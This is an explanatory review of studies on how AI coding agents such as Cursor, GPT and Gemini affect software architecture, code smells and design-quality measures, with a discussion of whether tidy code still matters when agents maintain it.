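- **Hub-like dependency:** many parts depend on one component, which itself depends on many others.
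- **God component:** one oversized package does too many jobs.

| | Estimated effect of adopting agents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12.8% | +4% to +22% |
| Number of architectural smells | +1.1% | −8% to +11% |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | −11% to −2% |

The last row looks like an improvement, but it is not one. The projects had about as many smells as before, spread over more code. Larsen and Moghaddam point this out themselves, and warn that any measure "per thousand lines" can mislead when AI also changes the number of lines. (The first two rows imply a fall of about 10%. The published figure is smaller because the researchers added 1 to each density before taking logarithms.)

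The researchers found no evidence that agents harmed the architecture of established projects within six months. That conclusion is reasonable, but the interval for the change in the number of smells reaches +11%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. The total also consists mostly of cyclic dependencies. An average snapshot had 333 of them and fewer than ten of each other smell. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but this was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing four smells.

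Larsen and Moghaddam also lost 29 of their 180 matched projects, mainly because Arcan ran out of memory on the largest ones, where architecture probably matters most.

### Why a warning need not mean a bad architecture

The two repository studies can both be right, because most of the warnings concern code inside a function or file, while architecture is about how the parts connect. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier finding that 33.8% of static analysis warnings never occurred alongside an architectural smell. They suggest that AI may write more complicated code within each part while respecting the boundaries between parts, but they did not test this.

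Of the two online shops, the one that is harder to change could pass every check. In the shop with a separate pricing part, the function that calculates tax might contain dozens of conditions for different countries and products. A tool would warn about its complexity, although the function is in the right place. In the four-part shop, which is harder to change, each part might have a short, tidy tax calculation that causes no warning. Arcan would find nothing wrong there either, because the four parts do not call one another and so form no cycles or hubs. A tool that searches for duplicated code might detect the repetition, but only if the four calculations are similar enough.

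### Ten applications generated with Cursor

Established projects already have a structure for an agent to follow. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what Cursor produced when it had no existing structure. A researcher used it to generate ten applications, including an online shop, a social network and a till system, and wrote none of the code by hand. The applications averaged 16,965 lines in 114 files.

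In a pilot with less structured prompting, the programs stopped running or had serious logic errors as they grew. For the main study, the researcher had Cursor draft a list of requirements and a sequence of features, then corrected both. Cursor built one feature at a time, and the researcher tested each before starting the next.

Two researchers ran the finished applications and found that they met 91% of their requirements on average. Of the 16 failures, 11 were missing features and five were errors in logic. The 91% somewhat overstates the applications' success, because Cursor had helped write the requirements.

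Two tools then searched for design issues. CodeScene reported 1,305, most often duplicated code (383), functions with too many possible paths (377) and overlong functions (171). SonarQube reported 4,805, but the researchers rejected 1,612 as false alarms. For example, it flagged underscores in the class names of a WordPress plugin, although WordPress recommends them.

Many of the remaining 3,193 SonarQube issues have little to do with how a program is divided. In 540 of them, a component built with React, a user interface toolkit, did not declare what kind of data it expected. Another 128 were about which of two names to use for the same browser object.

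Some of the CodeScene issues did concern design. In a vocabulary application, Cursor had written separate functions for easy, medium and hard quizzes. They contained about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones, so a developer would have to fix the same bug in three places. In an application for writing CVs, the file that handled requests for PDFs also contained the document templates and had grown to 1,693 lines.

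The study counted only design issues that the tools found. People tested the features and removed the false alarms, but nobody searched the applications for design faults that the tools had missed. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that unclear boundaries between parts, or parts that depend on each other too closely, may have gone undetected. An architect would be particularly interested in those faults, so the study's results cannot be used to check whether an architect's judgement is right. The study also had no human-written versions of the same applications, so the 1,305 issues don't show whether Cursor designed them better or worse than people would have.

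### How good the yardsticks are

The two tools agreed only weakly about which of the ten applications had the most issues per line, with a correlation of 0.35 between their rankings. SonarQube found the third-fewest issues per line in the WordPress plugin, while CodeScene found the second-most. The tools look for different things, so an expert could agree with one and contradict the other.

Scores can also improve without anyone fixing existing problems. One participant in the experiment by Borg and colleagues used the AI as heavily as possible and added 10,788 lines to the 2,500-line RecipeFinder. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The result had the second-highest CodeHealth of the first phase, at 8.88. CodeHealth is an average across files, weighted by size, so enough clean new code raises it even if the old problems remain. A developer who has to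 find something in the larger program may not consider it healthier.

Totals have the opposite weakness, because larger programs tend to have more of whatever is counted. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, had a team of AI agents write Python programs for five kinds of application, each at four levels of complexity. The correlation between the number of architectural smells and the number of lines was 0.94. Zhu and colleagues call this a law by which quality declines as volume grows, but a steady rate of smells per line would produce a similar correlation. They also had no human-written programs of similar size for comparison. More usefully, they observed that the agents divided programs into many files but scattered related functions among them. An architect who saw only the list of files might think such a program was well organised.

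*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) tested the measures more directly, using the board game Kalah. Each player has six hollows called houses and one called a store, all of which hold seeds. The study compared Java versions written by postgraduate students in 2021, before AI assistants were common, and in 2024 with versions written entirely by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the versions it compared passed the same 19 tests.

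The AI versions looked good on most of the usual measures. They were generally less complex in total, and two of the three models produced fewer code smells per line than the students did. Zhang and colleagues then checked how many of six concepts in the game's rules, such as the player, the house and the store, had their own class. The AI figures below are for prompts that specifically asked for classes matching the concepts.

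| | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with their own class, median out of 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Versions with a class for houses | 78% | 63% | 0% to 19% |
| Share of the code in the largest class, median | 31% | 40% | 41% to 52% |

When given no design advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically put the whole game into a single class. That program got a perfect score for cohesion, which measures how closely the contents of each class are related. But it also had more than 400 code smells per thousand lines, nearly all inside its functions, so whether the program looked good or bad depended on the measure.

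Zhang and colleagues regard the missing classes as oversimplification. This is plausible, but their count of concepts rests on its own assumptions. A list of 14 numbers can represent a Kalah board, and if the rules never change, that may be the better design. Separate classes for houses and stores become worthwhile when somebody wants them to behave differently. The students were also taking a course in software maintenance, which may have encouraged them to write more classes than the game needed. No tool could determine which design is better without information about what the game's owner would ask for next.

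### Whether tidy code still matters

All these measures depend on the assumption that badly designed code will slow somebody down. Participants at a meeting of about 60 software industry leaders in Switzerland disagreed about that assumption, according to *Software Design in the Agentic Age* (Verraes, 2026). Verraes, an engineer who took part, describes a dispute over fine-grained design, such as naming, duplication and how closely parts depend on each other.

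Some participants thought that agents had made these concerns largely obsolete. In their view, people need clear names and separate parts because they read slowly and changing code takes them a lot of work. The better version of Parnas's index program saved people work when the storage format changed, but that advantage shrinks if an agent can change every module in minutes and run the tests. A company that still paid for tidy code would then be spending money to help people who no longer read it.

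Others argued that agents need good design for much the same reasons as people. An agent can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and tangled code takes more work to process. Agents also imitate the code they find. An agent asked to add gift cards to the four-part shop might write a fifth price calculation because the other parts each have one. When an agent cannot fix a fault, a person has to fix it in code they have never seen. Verraes expects these faults to be the hardest and to have the most serious consequences.

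Verraes argues for keeping code tidy, because a company that turns out not to need tidy code can simply stop, while one that neglects its code and turns out to be wrong faces expensive repairs. He also wants people to be able to take over again if AI becomes too expensive. His approach makes sense as long as tidying costs little, and participants reported that agents could do much of it. Verraes recommends having an agent first write code that works. Conventional tools then look for code smells, and another agent decides which are worth fixing. Those smells are fixed one at a time.

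This could make the dispute about small faults matter less, but it repairs only what the tools detect. The four-part shop might go through the whole process without anyone questioning its four price calculations.

Verraes thinks that people still need to do the high-level design, with help from AI, and in particular to settle the domain model, a description of the things a business deals with and how they relate. When he gave an agent only his requirements, it often made dubious choices about how to structure the code and database. The program worked, but it was harder to understand and its database was slower. He got much better results when he supplied a domain model first. This is one engineer's experience, though it fits the Kalah study, in which more specific design advice generally led the models to represent more of the game's concepts.

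Some participants treated the specification as the real product. When an agent had trouble changing the code, they discarded the code and had it generated again. For them, a program poorly divided into parts would be a problem only until the next version. But a shop cannot regenerate its customers' past orders, so a mistake in how it stores them would remain after the code was rewritten. A mistake in its API could also be hard to fix if other companies' programs depend on it.

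### What an expert should be judging

Whether an expert's opinion of a design is valid depends on who will change the program. Borg and colleagues banned AI from the second phase of their experiment, so they measured how easily people could extend the code without it. If AI agents will make the changes, the relevant measures are how much computing an agent needs, how often it breaks something and how much of its work people have to check, none of which these studies measured.

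Experienced developers learned to dislike duplicated code by having to change it by hand. That dislike may be a good predictor of how much work code will take for people to maintain, but a poor one when an agent maintains it. The same doubt applies to the METR maintainers who rejected working patches because of their quality. Their objections may have been sound for projects that people maintain, but less important for a program that only agents will work on.

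In both cases, an expert still has to decide what the shop's database records about each order and which operations other companies' programs may use, because these are hard to change later. The tests also need more attention if agents will edit the code. In the four-part shop, a reviewer who accepts the repeated price calculations should at least insist on a test that compares the invoice amount with the amount the customer paid. The test that buys a kettle should then run again in every currency and for every tax rate, because otherwise an agent that updates only three of the four calculations will appear to have finished.
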